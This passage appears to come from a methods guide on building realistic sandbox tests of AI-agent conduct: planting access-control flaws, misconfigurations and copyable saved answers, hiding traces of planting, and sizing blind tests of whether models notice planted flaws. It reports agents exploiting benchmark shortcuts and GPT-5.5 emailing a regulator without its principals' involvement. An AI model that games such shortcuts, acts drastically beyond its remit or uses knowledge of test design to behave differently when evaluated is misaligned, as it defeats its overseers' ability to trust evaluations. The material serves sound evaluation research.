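Liu and colleagues test every repair with two programs, one that attempts the attack and one that uses the same feature legitimately. To detect unauthorised reading, they put a unique marker in the victim's data and check whether it appears in the attacker's response. To detect unauthorised changes, they check the database, because the server's reply may not show whether the data changed. Each attack that alters data then restores the original state, so that one test can't affect the next.

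The same method works for planting a flaw. The builder gives customer A an invoice with a unique reference number, then logs in as customer B and requests it. Customer B should be able to open the invoice only in the version with the planted flaw, while customer A should be able to open it in both versions.

The marker should look like an ordinary reference number, because the agent may read the database. The builder should add it only after the model has finished writing the flaw. Ram and colleagues had to discard 89 samples in which a model had found the secret and copied it into the code.

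A conduct test shouldn't require the flaw to break an existing test, as the system in *SWE-Hub* does. Liu and colleagues note that a project's tests rarely cover the particular page, action and user role involved in an access-control flaw. The invoice service's flaw would therefore be more natural if all the ordinary tests still passed and only the separate attack exposed it. The `==` version wouldn't meet this condition if any test opened an invoice as its owner, because that test would fail.

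A flaw can also be too destructive to use, like the configuration errors that stopped a program from starting. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), two language models and a rule-based tool injected faults into OpenStack, a system for running cloud services. In the 20 functions of its computing service that all three altered, the first model's faults crashed a service at startup in six cases, the second model's in five, and the tool's in one. The tool produced seven silent failures, where an operation appeared to succeed but left something unusable, while the first model produced two and the second produced four.

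These are small samples, but they are a useful warning because the researchers had trained both models on real bugs that had escaped testing.

### Making the surroundings ordinary

If the PDF feature adds 140 lines in three files and every other commit in the project changes five lines, the agent can find the suspicious commit without reading it. Commit size separated the planted changes in the AI Cyber Challenge in a similar way. To prevent this, the history should include several harmless features of about the same size. It's easy to get them by having one agent write ten features and keeping the correct ones along with the flawed one. The flaw also shouldn't always be in the newest commit.

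One of those harmless changes should be a correct version of the PDF feature, as a control. Duarte and colleagues gave their tool credit only if it reported a flaw in the vulnerable version and not in the repaired one, which reduced its score from 19 of 30 to 17. An agent that also reports a missing account check in the correct version may be guessing or routinely warning about anything involving permissions.

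Next, the builder should look for traces of the injection. Reversing a fix can leave behind a test for the deleted check, an unused function or a changelog entry. An agent's slip is likely to leave unusual names, long explanations or formatting that differs from the rest of the project. Running one formatter over the whole project is safer than tidying only the planted code, because selective tidying can itself leave a trace.

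A simple classifier can help find signs of planting that people miss. Ram and colleagues trained several classifiers on the text of their changes to test whether the samples revealed which client's system the original flaw had come from. The most accurate was right 66% of the time, compared with 64% for always naming the most common source. A builder could train the same kind of classifier to separate planted changes from real ones. All versions of one flaw should be kept together in either the training set or the test set, so that the classifier can't score well by recognising that flaw. If the classifier can't tell planted changes from real ones, that rules out crude differences in wording but not clues that require an understanding of the program.

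### How many judgements a blind test needs

In the blind test, judges receive whole projects with their histories and decide whether a given flaw was planted. Half of the flaws should be real. A few deliberately clumsy planted flaws, like those in Qi and colleagues' test, help show that the judges can notice something wrong.

The model under test should be one of the judges. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) use this approach for whole conversations in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, asking a model which of two transcripts is more realistic. They regard unprompted remarks about being tested as a lower bound on evaluation awareness, and the ability to tell the transcripts apart when asked as probably closer to an upper bound. By the same reasoning, a model that can't tell which flaw was planted when asked is unlikely to notice it during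 another task.

The usual formula gives the number of judgements needed to tell an accuracy of 60% from guessing:

```
n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))²
  ≈ 194
```

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, so pure guessing would produce a false positive about one time in 20. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that a real accuracy of 60% would produce a significant result four times out of five. Smaller differences need many more judgements:

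| Judges' true accuracy | Independent judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | about 780 |

The 194 judgements must be independent. If each person judges 20 flaws, with the correlation of 0.05 used in the SWE-Synth example, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 380 judgements from 19 people. Asking one language model about the same flaw 194 times gives hardly more information than asking it once.

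If judges are guessing, an equivalence test like Qi and colleagues' needs about 215 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of showing that their accuracy is between 40% and 60%. Narrowing the range to 45–55% raises the number to about 860.

The supply of real flaws may be a bigger obstacle. A test with 194 different flaws would need 97 real ones, but the two access-control collections contain at most 76 different ones. Several judges would therefore have to examine some of the same flaws, and the analysis would have to account for these repeated judgments.

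### Comparing the agent's behaviour

The last step is to give agents the same task in projects with the planted flaw and in projects with a matched real flaw, then compare how often they report the flaw, repair it without mentioning it, ignore it or use it. This test is needed because an agent might be able to tell a planted flaw from a real one and still treat them alike, or might react differently to two flaws that the judges couldn't tell apart. For the PDF feature, a good match would be a real download page that lacks an ownership check, in a project of similar size.

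If agents report the real flaw 40% of the time and the planted one 60% of the time, detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 97 usable runs of each version. A run is usable only if the agent reads the faulty function. If that happens in 40% of runs, the builder needs about 243 runs of each version to get 97 usable ones. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% would take about 388 usable runs of each.

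Even hundreds of runs with one pair of flaws provide evidence about that pair only, so it is better to spread the runs over several pairs. The comparison also can't show that the sandbox itself is convincing, because both flaws are inside it. An agent that suspects a test in both cases might treat the two flaws the same way.

### A misconfiguration and a shortcut

For a misconfiguration, the builder could copy the mistake of the MySQL user who tried to turn off network access by disabling the address and port lines. An agent editing the same settings file to increase a memory limit might claim that the database still accepts connections from other machines. Legal but mistaken settings were common in the field studies, so this type of flaw is well supported.

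To confirm the flaw, the builder would connect from a second machine in the sandbox, then check that `skip-networking` prevents the connection. The web service should work normally with the mistaken setting. A few harmless disabled settings would keep the two lines from standing out, and the file shouldn't contain a comment explaining what the imaginary administrator wanted. For the blind test, judges would see complete settings files from real and simulated systems. A matched real case is hard to find because people who ask for help online usually post only part of their configuration.

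*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) provides a small set of real shortcuts on which to model a planted one. It traces 19 of 24 tasks with exploitable shortcuts to hidden information that agents could reach or to failures in the scoring process. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from another benchmark. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where a program could read them.

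A builder could imitate this by asking an agent to speed up a monthly sales report and leaving the expected totals in a temporary folder, as if an earlier test run had failed to delete them. The claim would be that the agent calculates the totals instead of copying them. The instructions must forbid using saved results, because developers often have good reasons to reuse them.

The builder can check that the task works with two trial programs, one that copies the saved totals and one that calculates them. Both should get full marks, and the second shows that an honest solution is possible. After the agent finishes, the builder can run its program on new sales data, where only a real calculation will give the right totals. The folder should contain other temporary files of similar size, and no file should have a name like `answers`. The matched comparison could use a benchmark that exposes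 saved results by accident.

### Where the goals conflict

Reversing a fix restores a mistake that a developer really made, but the model's training data may have included the repair. De Rosa and colleagues checked for this by comparing their target functions and the related repairs with every example they had used to train their models. A builder who tests a commercial model can't do that, because its training data is secret. Duarte and colleagues used only flaws published in 2025 or later, but newer models may have been trained on some of those too.

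Private code avoids the problem of memorised repairs, if the builder can get permission to use it. Otherwise, a reasonable compromise is to rebuild a real flaw in a different program, as Ram and colleagues did. The model may identify the kind of mistake, as any experienced developer would, without being able to reproduce the exact repair from memory. The drawback is that somebody has to write a new feature around the flaw, and that feature may look contrived.

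Like the planted password, a flaw may look staged if it is easy to find and go unread if it is well hidden. If only one agent in ten opens the file, the comparison that needs 97 usable runs will take about 970 runs in total. Putting the flaw next to the function the agent has to edit seems a sensible compromise.

Making a test more realistic can also make it harder to know what the test measures. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a model revise each step of a simulated test to look more like normal use. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the judge and the model under test, it judged the simulation more realistic than a real conversation in 26% of comparisons, up from 10% before the revisions (50% would mean no preference). But the revised tests followed their original instructions less closely for all four models. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 often took drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator,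 when it found wrongdoing and couldn't reach anyone in charge. The more realistic versions never created that situation, so its misconduct score fell partly because the test had changed.

In the invoice service, a similar process might make the code more natural by adding a shared permission check that removes the flaw. The builder should therefore repeat the attack after every change meant to improve realism. Ahlqvist and colleagues still found more realistic results among tests that had kept to their instructions, so realism doesn't always conflict with following the instructions.

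Official repairs to real software can also be wrong, which leaves the correct version uncertain. Liu and colleagues found that five of the 46 official repairs they tested failed either the attack test or the legitimate-use test. In one medical records program, the repair looked up an appointment's position in the patient's list but treated position 0, the first position, as though the appointment were missing. For almost two years, patients could be refused access to the first appointment on their own list. A builder who used that repair as the correct version would be comparing two flawed versions of the program.

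Large projects may also contain unknown flaws. While repairing a known vulnerability in Apache InLong, a data-processing program, a model accidentally fixed another that had gone unnoticed for more than three years. If an agent reports a flaw other than the planted one, a person should check the report before scoring it as a mistake.

### How this compares with published guidance

The closest general guide is Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It advises builders to clear data from earlier tasks, keep agents away from the answers, show that each task can be solved and investigate odd results in trial runs. *Establishing Best Practices* applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task design in seven, scoring in seven and reporting in all ten. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gives an example in which trial runs on unprepared projects exposed shortcuts that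 the researchers then closed.

The checklist is for tests of ability, so it treats every shortcut as a defect. A conduct test needs the planted shortcut to stay open and all the accidental ones to be closed. None of the ten checks on task design asks whether an agent could recognise part of the environment as planted. Published work covers the remaining steps unevenly:

| Step | Closest published practice | What is still inference |
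|---|---|---|
| Choose the flaw from real records | De Rosa and colleagues train fault-writing models on real bugs | Matching the type, size and place of a sandbox flaw |
| Confirm that it works | Liu and colleagues test both attacks and legitimate use | Requiring the project's own tests to keep passing |
| Add harmless changes of similar size | Qi and colleagues match the sizes of injected and real edits | Building a whole project history this way |
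| Remove traces | Ram and colleagues try to identify a flaw's source from its text | Using classifiers to find planted flaws |
| Run a blind test | Ahlqvist and colleagues compare whole transcripts | Judging one flaw inside a complete project |
| Compare behaviour with a matched real flaw | None known | The whole step |
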